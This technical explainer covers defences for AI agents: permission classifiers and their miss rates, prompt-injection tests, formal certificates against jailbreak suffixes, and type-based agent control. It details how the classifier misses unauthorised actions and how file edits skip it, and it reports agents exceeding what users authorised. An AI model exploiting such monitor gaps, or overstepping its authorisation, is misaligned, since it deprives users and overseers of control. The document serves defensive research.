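The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something, or the results of tools, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A fast first stage blocks anything that looks doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first blocked. A separate filter scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to suspicious ones.

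Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Size | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

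The second stage makes the tool far less annoying, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

Auto mode missed nine of 52 dangerous actions, or 17%, but the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30% (the Wilson interval is 9.4% to 29.7%, and the exact interval is 8.2% to 30.3%). It blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, with a Wilson interval of only 0.3% to 0.5%. The company therefore knows how often auto mode blocks harmless actions much more precisely than how often it misses dangerous ones. This is hard to avoid, because employees produce thousands of harmless actions in ordinary work and very few dangerous ones.

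The 6.6% figure is probably an average over repeated runs, because no whole number of failures out of 52 gives that percentage. As with the 47 banking combinations, repeated runs would not enlarge the sample. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that everyone overlooked. A classifier may well tend to overlook the same ones.

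In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The guarantee therefore depends mainly on the classifier judging consent correctly.

Later versions added what Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls hard denies, categories of action that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. One such category is sending secrets to an outside service. Under these rules, the user's consent no longer matters, but a model still has to recognise that an action falls into the category, so the rules don't give the universal guarantee that a list of permitted addresses would.

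The company also paid for outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic never saw some of the attacks, so the improvement was not limited to familiar examples. But the re-test used the same attacks for both versions, so it doesn't show how the new version would perform against attackers who studied it and adapted.

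In another test, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.4% at 95% confidence. If each scenario counts as only one trial, the limit is 4.1%.

This result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. Without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same models, or about two in 2,160 if each of the three faced all 720. The models had therefore resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, which left few for auto mode to stop. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, rather than the models it tested.

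### Human approvers as a fallible check

A company might still prefer a human reviewer to a classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions, but the comparison depends on how many the reviewer would miss. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the requests they see. That rate alone doesn't prove they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were harmless.

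To test people's attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, and auto mode judged the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
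|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone, so a second check of this kind adds very little. The testers approved 95% of the commands that auto mode missed (110 of 116) and 85% of those it caught. Their mistakes therefore overlapped with auto mode's slightly more than chance would predict.

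The testers also became less attentive. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The difference between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance, but it may not apply to every reviewer. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing at risk. An engineer who knows a production system and fears breaking it would probably read more carefully, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to such systems. The company also chose the dangerous commands and doesn't specify how many different ones there were. If there were only 20 or so, the interval around auto mode's 89% would be much wider than a sample of 1,053 suggests.

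Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work and habits.

When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39% of plans. Many of these rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a concern about danger, but they show that users read the plans. This favours having the office assistant ask for a few confirmations that show the amount and the recipient, rather than for approval of every step. The company should also measure how often its employees approve a wrong payment, as it would for a model.

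### The AmPermBench stress test

An independent test of auto mode found a much higher miss rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. In each case, fixed rules determine which items the user has authorised the agent to change, but the request is often vaguely worded and similar items belong to other people. There is no attacker, and the danger is that the agent will change more than the user authorised.

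Ji and colleagues ran each request once, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, and obtained 253 actions that changed something. A language model compared each action with the list of authorised items. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44. Reversing the other six would have changed the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%). Ji and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole requests, because actions from the same request are not independent.

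Some of these actions never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it sometimes edited a project file that recorded the jobs or the stored items. Auto mode allows edits in the project folder without a check, on the assumption that dangerous actions go through shell commands.

| | Unauthorised actions | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
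| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The file edits make up 44% of the misses, but they account for much less of the gap between this result and Anthropic's 17%. If the classifier had evaluated them and missed the same share as it did elsewhere, the overall miss rate would have been about 70%, which narrows the 64-point gap by 11 points. Even if the classifier had caught all 51 file edits, it would have missed 64 of 142, or 45%, which is above the top of the interval around Anthropic's figure.

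Most of the gap must therefore come from the actions the classifier did see, most likely because the benchmark is harder. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side, and they warn against comparing their rate directly with one from ordinary use. The classifier also lacks information it needs. If the agent looks up a list of jobs and cancels one that belongs to a colleague, the classifier sees the job's name but not the list, so it may have no way to tell whose job it is. Anthropic accepts this weakness to keep attackers' text away from the classifier.

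The classifier also produced more false positives on the benchmark, where it blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it evaluated, than in Anthropic's own traffic, where it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The share of requests that the agent completed safely rose from 29.7% without auto mode to 32.8% with it, a difference of four requests out of 128, which could easily be chance.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of tasks. File clean-up accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, including 49 of the 51 that skipped the classifier. In the job-cancellation tasks, the miss rate was 53.1%. A different mix of maintenance work could have produced an overall rate of 60% or 90% with the same classifier.

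These results date from April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since then. But *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tested version 2.1.288 of Claude Code, reports that file operations already allowed inside the working directory still skip the classifier. This omission now affects more people, because auto mode has been the default on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). To measure how well such a system protects it, a company should count every dangerous action the agent completes, including those the classifier never evaluates.

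## Mathematical certificates for the model's own behaviour

A test result covers only inputs like those tested, however many tests there are. A certificate covers a whole set of inputs, including ones nobody has tried. To certify a neural network *f* is to prove that

for every input *x* in a set *X*, the output *f*(*x*) is in a permitted set *Y*.

For example, *X* could be every image whose pixels each differ in brightness by at most 1% from those in a photo of a stop sign, and *Y* could be the single answer "stop sign". Nobody can prove that the office assistant's model rejects every fraudulent invoice, partly because that property has no complete specification, but some narrower certificates are achievable.

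### Proofs from the network's weights

A simple network alternates weighted sums with a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero (*y* = max(0, *z*)). An exact verifier writes each ReLU as a choice between two cases (*z* ≥ 0 and *y* = *z*, or *z* ≤ 0 and *y* = 0) and uses a constraint solver to search for an input in *X* whose output is outside *Y*. If no such input exists, the property holds; otherwise, the solver returns one as a counterexample. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, so exact solving is practical only if the solver can rule out most of them in large groups.

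Approximate methods instead calculate a range for each number in the network, layer by layer. For example, a tiny network might compute max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), with *x* between −1 and 1. Each term is between 0 and 1, so these methods give an upper bound of 2 on the output. The true maximum is 1, because at least one of the terms is always 0. The bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5.

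There are two ways to tighten the bound. One is to bound each term by a straight line in *x* instead of a constant. Here max(0, *x*) ≤ (1 + *x*)/2 and max(0, −*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2, and the two right-hand sides add up to 1. The other is to split the range at *x* = 0 and treat each half separately, which is called branch and bound. With enough splits, the approximate method becomes exact for ReLU networks.

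According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the best tools now combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The competition sets tasks of very different sizes:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | The class is the same throughout a box around variants of a sentence |
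| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about which turn to advise |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The class survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The class survives changes to some or all of the pixels |

The table lists the tasks the organisers set, and the tools don't solve all of them. The number of parameters is also a weak measure of difficulty, since a proof about changes to one pixel in a huge network can be easier than a proof about changes to every pixel in a small one. The vision transformers are the models in the table most similar to language models, but they have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger.

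The collision-avoidance rules show how much the tools have improved. Some of the original proofs took days or never finished, whereas the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. But *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still calls the verification of neural networks an open problem.

A certificate of this kind also depends on the verifier, which belongs in the TCB unless something else checks its proofs. In a 2025 competition, the second-placed tool gave five wrong or unsupported answers alongside 2,437 correct ones. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs on hardware that rounds. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and not on another.

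### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier *g* from the original classifier *f* and proves a property of *g* without analysing the network's internals. To classify *x*, the defender adds random noise to *x* many times, runs *f* on each noisy copy, and takes the majority answer. The noise in each input value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*.

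Suppose *f* gives the answer "fraud" on a share *p* of all possible noisy copies of *x*. If an attacker moves *x* by a distance *d*, the noisy copies move too, but the two clouds of copies overlap. The worst possible *f* would put all its "fraud" answers on the copies that become rarest after the move. For bell-curve noise, those copies lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the share of "fraud" answers after the move is still at least

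Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below *z*. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive this formula, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, from a more general argument that also covers text. The majority answer stays "fraud" as long as the share is above one half, which gives the certified radius:

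*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*).

The defender can't know *p* exactly, so he uses a lower confidence limit from the binomial formula. Suppose the classifier reads scanned invoices, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and *σ* is 0.5. The defender draws 1,000 noisy copies of one scan, and the classifier labels all of them "fraud". With 99.9% confidence, *p* is at least 0.001^(1/1000) = 0.9931. Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is 2.46, so *R* = 0.5 × 2.46 = 1.23.

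Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An attacker within the radius could turn one pixel from black to white, or change 10,000 pixels by 0.012 each. No change within the radius can alter the majority answer, even if the attacker has full knowledge of *f* and unlimited computing time.

The remaining 0.1% is the probability that the defender's sample was unlucky. As in the Miller–Rabin test, the attacker can't influence the draws if the noise is fresh and unpredictable. The defender can reduce this probability to one in a billion with the same 1,000 copies, which shrinks the radius only from 1.23 to 1.02.

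The certificate establishes that every scan within the radius gets the same answer, but not that "fraud" is the right answer. That answer is the one an ideal vote over all possible noise would give, so a program that takes a finite sample should decline to answer when the vote is close.

### Noise for text

A designer can't add 0.012 to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) therefore hides randomly chosen tokens from the model instead of adding bell-curve noise. The same proof idea works. Let the defender hide each token with probability *β*, and let the attacker replace *d* tokens. In a share *β*ᵈ of the copies, all *d* replaced positions are hidden, and the attack makes no difference. If a detector flags a share *p* of the copies of the original text, it must flag at least

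*p* − (1 − *β*ᵈ)

of the copies of the altered one.

With *β* = 0.1 and two replaced tokens, only 1% of the copies hide both. If the detector flagged 99.5% of the original's copies, the formula guarantees that it will flag at least 0.995 − 0.99 = 0.5% after the attack. That is far below a majority, so the defender has to flag a prompt even when very few of its copies look harmful. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at about one copy in 22,000. Using a variant that swaps tokens at random instead of hiding them, they certified a detector built on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens, with a million samples per prompt and 99% confidence for each prompt. When they raised the threshold to 10% in a set of representative cases, the average number of replaced tokens they could certify against fell to zero.

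A radius of two tokens is small, but it can't be much larger for short prompts. If a request is harmful because of one verb and one noun, replacing both makes it harmless, and a detector that still flagged it would be wrong. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that their test prompts keep their meaning through about 2.12 replacements on average. Their certificates don't cover inserted or deleted tokens.

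Other certificates for text depend on an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on them, and follows the majority of the results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calculates the defence's probability of success with the formula for a majority vote. If each altered copy is harmless with probability 0.8, at least half of ten copies are harmless with probability 99.4%. To calculate the probability for a single copy, the proof assumes that an attack always fails once *k* of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks declines gradually as more characters change. It substitutes a weaker assumption that fits the attacks it examined, but an attacker can look for an attack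 that does not fit.

### Erase-and-check

A better certificate is possible when the attacker can only add text. Some attacks append a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request, and the model then complies. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, counter such suffixes with a procedure called erase-and-check. It needs a safety filter, which is a classifier that labels a text as harmful or safe, and a maximum suffix length *d*:

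1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains.
3. Repeat until *d* tokens are gone.
4. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any version, and safe otherwise.

Suppose someone asks for an email that will trick a customer into revealing her password, and adds a three-token suffix. The filter may miss the full prompt and the versions with one or two tokens removed, but removing the third token leaves the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the procedure flags the prompt. This proof holds for every suffix of up to *d* tokens, however the attacker found it.

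With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of 520 harmful requests. With DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the task, they certified all 120 they tested. They didn't need to run any attacks, because the procedure's accuracy under attack is at least as high as the filter's accuracy on the plain requests. The guarantee holds for every suffix added to a certified request, but the share of requests that can be certified was only measured on a sample. By the clean-run formula, DistilBERT could still miss up to 2.5% of similar requests.

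The number of filter calls depends on where the attacker may add text. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the largest numbers are:

| Attacker may add | Filter calls |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 20 separate tokens anywhere | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

Every extra call is another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts, independently each time, 21 calls would flag 2% of harmless prompts and 1,811 calls would flag 84%. Real errors are far from independent, and training can reduce false alarms. Kumar and colleagues included shortened versions of safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data, and the procedure then accepted about 98% of safe prompts even when it erased blocks of up to 30 tokens anywhere in the prompt. Llama 2 accepted 97% with suffixes of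 up to 20 tokens, but its performance fell faster when the erased block could be anywhere. For scattered tokens, running time is the tighter limit, since allowing for six of them took DistilBERT 28 seconds per prompt.

Erase-and-check produces some false alarms by design. A harmful request followed by "explain why nobody should do this" may be harmless as a whole, but the method flags it because the first half is harmful on its own.

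### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Several recent papers use the word "certificate" for something weaker than a proof. *Lumos* (2025), for example, specifies a distribution of prompts, draws independent samples from it, and estimates the probability that the system responds safely, with a binomial confidence interval.

Other work removes one of the two sources of chance. A language model's token probabilities are computable, so a verifier can explore possible responses to one prompt and add up their probabilities. If it has found safe responses with total probability 0.70 and forbidden ones with 0.05, the probability of a forbidden response must be between 5% and 30%. *BEAVER* (2025) samples prompts, but calculates the bounds for each prompt without sampling responses. In one test, a prompt counted as risky if the model would reveal an email address from the leaked Enron archive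 with probability above 10%. From 300 prompts, *BEAVER* concluded with 95% confidence that, for each of five models, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in its distribution were risky. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also bounds the risk of a single prompt. It steers the model towards harmful responses, because ordinary sampling almost never produces one and so usually gives a lower bound of zero.

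A company that tries several versions of a judge's instructions and keeps the best needs a wider margin of error, because the best version may have scored well by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the permitted error probability among the candidates. If the chosen version misses none of 1,000 malicious examples, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of missed attacks is 0.6% when there were 20 candidates, up from 0.3% when there was only one.

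The distribution may consist entirely of attacks, but it has to stay the same, as with any measured rate. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) requires a new calculation whenever the prompts, the model that generates the responses or its sampling settings change. Smoothing and erase-and-check do not depend on the distribution of inputs within their sets, because their proofs cover the worst input there.

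### Attackers who rewrite the whole text

The main objection to certificates for text is that attackers aren't confined to the certified set. Limits such as two replaced tokens or a 20-token suffix make a proof easier, but someone who wants a harmful answer can translate the request, turn it into a story or write a new prompt from scratch. Chen and colleagues accept that their guarantees are local and that they don't cover a whole deployed system.

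Enlarging the set is hard because nobody has a mathematical description of "every text with the same meaning". For the sentence classifiers in the verification competition, the designers tried to do it by generating variants of each sentence, changing characters and words and having a language model paraphrase it. A second model turned each variant into 30 numbers, and the verifier tried to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box containing all the variants. The box includes infinitely many points, but a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside it.

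The best reply is to certify only narrow classifiers with short, structured inputs, so that the certified set can include every input the classifier will ever receive. The office assistant's invoice classifier is a fair test of this approach.

Suppose first that the classifier reads the invoice as text. A smoothing certificate around a known fake covers fakes that differ from it in about two tokens, and the attacker has no reason to stay that close. Stability is also the wrong goal for much of an invoice, because the answer should change if one token of the account number changes or $900 becomes $9,000. Erase-and-check would guarantee that if the filter recognises a fake, it will still recognise it with any 20 tokens added to the end, but not that it will recognise a different fake written by the attacker.

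Now suppose the program reduces each invoice to five numbers: its amount as a share of the order's value, the days since the order, the payments already made on that order, the supplier's past invoices and the days until payment is due. The parser refuses any number outside a fixed range. However the attacker words his email, the classifier receives a point in a five-dimensional box, and a verifier can try to prove a property for every point in the box. The collision-avoidance networks also have five inputs, so this is a realistic number of inputs for a verifier.

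The property has to be worth proving. A proof that the network refuses every invoice above 110% of the order's value would add nothing, because ordinary code can refuse those invoices. It is more useful to prove that raising the amount, with the other four numbers unchanged, never turns a refusal into an approval. Like noninterference, this property compares two runs, so a monitor can't enforce it. The competition's original specification language couldn't express properties that involve applying the same network twice, but Ladner and colleagues report that the version released in 2026 can.

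If the verifier succeeds, the company has a universal guarantee about the classifier, but no guarantee that the five numbers given to it are correct. Four of them can come from the company's own records and the calendar, once the program knows which order the invoice belongs to. A quarantined model may misread the amount, but if the monitor pays exactly the amount the classifier received, the misreading can't lead to a larger payment than the classifier approved. A dishonest supplier can still quote a genuine open order and bill for goods he never sent. The five numbers would be the same as for an honest invoice, so the company would also have to record deliveries to catch him.

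## Letting the model write code and proofs that a small checker verifies

A network verifier proves properties of the model itself, which is feasible only for small models with narrow jobs. Another approach is to have the model produce an artefact, such as a program, together with evidence that it meets a stated requirement. A trusted checker then accepts or rejects the artefact, so no proof about the model is needed. The TCB includes the checker and the requirement but not the model.

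### Checking is easier than finding

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication. It makes no difference whether the factors came from a mathematician or a pair of dice. More generally, let *S* be a specification, *a* an artefact and *e* the evidence for it. A checker is sound if

for every *a* and every *e*: if the checker accepts *a* and *e* for *S*, then *a* satisfies *S*.

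George Necula and Peter Lee applied this idea to software in 1996, under the name proof-carrying code. They wanted an operating system to run small programs from strangers at full speed, without watching each memory access. It works as follows:

1. The operating system publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the network packet it receives.
2. The stranger sends machine code with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy.
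3. The operating system calculates, from the code itself, a formula that is true only if the code is safe.
4. A small checker confirms that the attached proof proves that formula.

If an attacker alters the code in transit, the formula usually changes and the proof no longer proves it. If the proof is still valid, the altered code is also safe, so the system doesn't need to know who wrote it.

Many proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking formal proofs, share a design that goes back to Robin Milner's LCF system of the 1970s. In LCF, only a small kernel containing the rules of logic can create values of the data type "theorem". The rest of the program can search for proofs by any method, but it has to use the kernel to produce a theorem. The kernel of one descendant, HOL Light, has about 400 lines of code, which meets Anderson's requirement that a trusted part be small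 enough to analyse.

A sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, so a model's randomness affects only how long it takes to find a valid one. If each attempt independently produces a valid proof with probability *q*, the model needs 1/*q* attempts on average, and the chance that it still has no valid proof after *k* attempts is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. For example, if *q* is 5%, the model needs 20 attempts on average, and the chance that it still has no valid proof after 90 attempts is less than 1%.

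The model may not succeed. If the statement is false, *q* is zero, so a practical system needs a limit on attempts. Checkers can also have bugs, and a model that reads the error messages and tries again may trigger one by chance. The more attempts a system allows, the more it depends on the checker being correct.

### ShannonProver

Cryptographers often prove a scheme secure through a series of "games". They start with a game in which an attacker faces the real scheme, change it in small steps, and bound how much each step can alter the attacker's chance of winning. EasyCrypt is a proof assistant for such arguments, but writing out every detail for it can take experts months.

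Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *ShannonProver*, have language models do most of this work. A human expert writes the specification, which consists of the scheme, the definition of security and the assumptions. One agent splits the main theorem into intermediate games and lemmas. Other agents prove the lemmas one step at a time:

1. An agent reads the current goal and chooses a tactic, which is a command that carries out a proof step.
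2. EasyCrypt accepts the tactic and shows the new goal, or rejects it and leaves the proof unchanged.
3. If an agent reaches a dead end, it can undo steps. If it gets stuck, an ordinary program starts another agent on a different branch.
4. When a proof seems finished, the system writes it into the source file and recompiles the whole file from scratch. It refuses the proof if any "admit" remains, a command that skips a goal without proving it.

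The agents may not change the main theorem or the definitions they were given. Otherwise they could weaken the theorem or add a convenient assumption, and EasyCrypt would accept the result.

Ma and colleagues also tested a component that shows the agent which lemmas apply at each step and fills in routine details. Agents with this component proposed invalid tactics about as often as agents without it, though more often on one kind of lemma. But they used a much smaller share of their budget recovering from these errors.

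Given only the specification and the main theorem, the system proved the security of ChaCha20-Poly1305, an encryption scheme used on the web, in about 5 hours for about $420. The original proof took experts an estimated several person-months. That proof is public, so the models may have seen it during training. The new proof is still valid, but the system may be slower on new schemes.

The test on CMAC, a method for authenticating messages, used expert proofs that were never published. Here the system received the experts' lemmas and only had to prove them. Of 333 statements, 304 now have proofs, five of which were already in the original. The 29 without proofs include the main security theorem, so this work neither completes the proof for CMAC nor guarantees its security.

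Errors in most of ShannonProver's roughly 89,000 lines of code can only waste time. But the TCB is larger than a small kernel, because EasyCrypt doesn't have a tiny core like HOL Light's and relies on separate automatic solvers for many small goals. About 3,000 lines of ShannonProver extend EasyCrypt, and they also belong to the TCB if the final check uses the extended version.

### TypeGuard

Few office tasks justify a long formal proof. A type checker provides evidence with less effort, because it checks from the program's text whether it obeys certain rules. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026) reports on a talk by the computer scientist Erik Meijer, who uses types to separate the actions an agent proposes from their effects in the world.

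TypeGuard, which its designers have since renamed ELBA, requires an agent to write its actions as a program in the language Haskell. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, explain how a developer can turn a policy into types. For the office assistant, the developer might provide two functions:

```
findSupplier :: Name -> OfficeIO (Approved Account)
pay          :: Approved Account -> Amount -> OfficeIO ()
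```

Only the developer's library can create values of type `Approved Account`, much as only LCF's kernel can create theorems. `findSupplier` returns one if the name is on the supplier list. An account number copied from an email is ordinary text, so a program that passes it to `pay` doesn't compile.

The agent also can't bypass `pay` by contacting the bank directly. In Haskell, a program's type shows what effects it may have. General network access has the type `IO`, while the agent's program must have the type `OfficeIO`, which covers only the functions in the library. Safe Haskell, a restricted version of the language, removes the features that would let a program have effects not shown in its type.

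If the program doesn't compile, the model receives the error and tries again before any tool runs. A compiled program can call the model again with data it has just read, and the new code must satisfy the same types or stricter ones. The agent can therefore read an email before deciding what to do next, which CaMeL cannot do if its plan has no branch for that case.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language guarantees for all well-typed programs still holds when programs can call a model. A call to the model is equivalent to an ordinary function that obtains some text, checks its type, and runs it only if it passes, and the language's guarantee already covers every such function. The proof treats the model as an arbitrary function that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. This assumption is enough for properties that a single run can violate, but comparing the distributions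 of random runs needs a treatment like the one Garby and colleagues gave LLMbda.

Types alone can't enforce a monthly cap, because the running total is unknown when the program compiles. The `pay` function would still have to check the cap at run time. TypeGuard also checks its information-flow labels at run time, so a program that compiles may stop after it has already sent an email.

Types can guarantee where a value came from, but not that it suits the task. Zhou and colleagues had agents write bibliographies and used types to ensure that every entry came from a publications database, though a bibliography citing an irrelevant paper from the database would also have compiled. None of the 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

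### Tacit

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use Scala 3, a language whose compiler can track capabilities. In their system, Tacit, a capability is a program value that lets its holder do something, such as open a folder or use the network. Each function's type records which capabilities the function can use.

Tacit keeps secret data in a container called `Classified`. A program can transform the contents only with a function that uses no capabilities at all:

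```
secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)            // compiles
secret.map(text => { mail.send(text); text })   // rejected
```

The second line doesn't compile because its function uses `mail`. If the agent prints a secret, the user sees the text, but the model receives only a row of asterisks. A separate trusted model can summarise the secret, and the summary stays in a container too.

The compiler also limits how long a capability lasts. A program can get access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to keep that access after the block ends. *LACUNA* (2026) applies the same tracking to programs with gaps that a model fills. The model's code can use only the capabilities available at the gap.

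Both systems depend on a full compiler being correct, and Tacit also relies on an experimental compiler feature. In this respect they are weaker than proof-carrying code, which checks the finished machine code and so doesn't depend on the compiler. Odersky and colleagues also exclude leaks through timing, wrong answers, and the behaviour of outside programs the agent may start. Tacit doesn't stop an injected instruction from influencing the agent, so the agent may still misuse any capability it legitimately has.

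### Results on AgentDojo

Zhou and colleagues compared TypeGuard and CaMeL on the 21 tasks in AgentDojo's Slack environment. The table shows how many tasks each completed without attacks.

| Model | TypeGuard, policies off | TypeGuard, policies on | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
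| Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

With policies on, TypeGuard completed more tasks than CaMeL, although 21 tasks are too few to measure the gap precisely. It also took about three times as long, mainly because its agents call the model again as they read new data. Policies sharply reduced completion in both systems because many Slack tasks require information flows that no safe policy would allow.

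None of the benchmark's ordinary attacks succeeded against either system, even with the policies off, so they again tested little. In a harder evaluation, with 735 attacked runs per model, TypeGuard without policies resisted 58% to 85% of the injections, depending on the model. With policies, it resisted all of them and completed 40% to 48% of the tasks. The benchmark had counted 29 runs as successful attacks, but Zhou and colleagues reclassified them after finding that the agent had only opened a fixed web address, which their policies allow because it reveals nothing.

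In tests on all four AgentDojo environments, Tacit blocked every injection except one and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. Odersky and colleagues also built their own test with secret files and ran 131 trials with each of two models. No secret leaked when the files were in containers. Without containers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 120 injections but revealed secrets in two of the 11 trials where the user asked for them directly or under a false pretext. MiniMax M2.5 revealed them in eight of those 11.

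Rejected programs caused little delay. TypeGuard's agents needed an average of 0.13 retries per run, and only 7 of 2,688 runs reached the retry limit. In customer-service tasks, between 0.3% and 7.9% of the programs written for Tacit needed a retry, depending on the model and task type. Agents using Tacit completed slightly more of those tasks than agents making ordinary tool calls, but did slightly worse on a software-repair test, scoring 41.7% against 43.3%.

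### "Pay the usual supplier"

A checker establishes only that the code meets its formal specification. If a model also translates the user's request into that specification, a valid proof may establish a property the user didn't ask for.

Suppose the user writes, "Pay the usual paper supplier $400," and the company's records for the past year show:

| Supplier | Paper orders paid | Latest payment |
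|---|---|---|
| Acme | 8 | June |
| Birch | 3 | September |

Let *n*(*b*) be the number of paper orders paid to supplier *b*, and *t*(*b*) the date of the latest payment. A model could formalise "usual" in either of these ways:

- **Most frequent:** if the program pays *b*, then *n*(*b*) ≥ *n*(*c*) for every supplier *c*.
- **Most recent:** if the program pays *b*, then *t*(*b*) ≥ *t*(*c*) for every supplier *c*.

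A program that pays Acme satisfies the first formula, and one that pays Birch satisfies the second. The model can prove both claims, and a sound checker will accept both proofs. If the company switched to Birch in July, paying Acme is a mistake, but the proof can't reveal it. The monitor won't stop the payment either, since both suppliers are on the list and the amount is below $1,000.

A program that pays nobody, or that pays the right supplier twice, would also satisfy both formulas. The formulas differ in security because a dishonest supplier on the list could become the most recent one by getting a single small invoice paid, but would need many paid invoices to become the most frequent.

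The guarantee is conditional, as defined earlier, because it depends on the judgement that the formula means what the user meant. Few users could check the formula, but most could answer "Pay Birch $400, once?" The system could also have the model write several formulas and ask the user only if they lead to different payments. This would catch the disagreement over whether to pay Acme or Birch, but not an error that all the formulas share.

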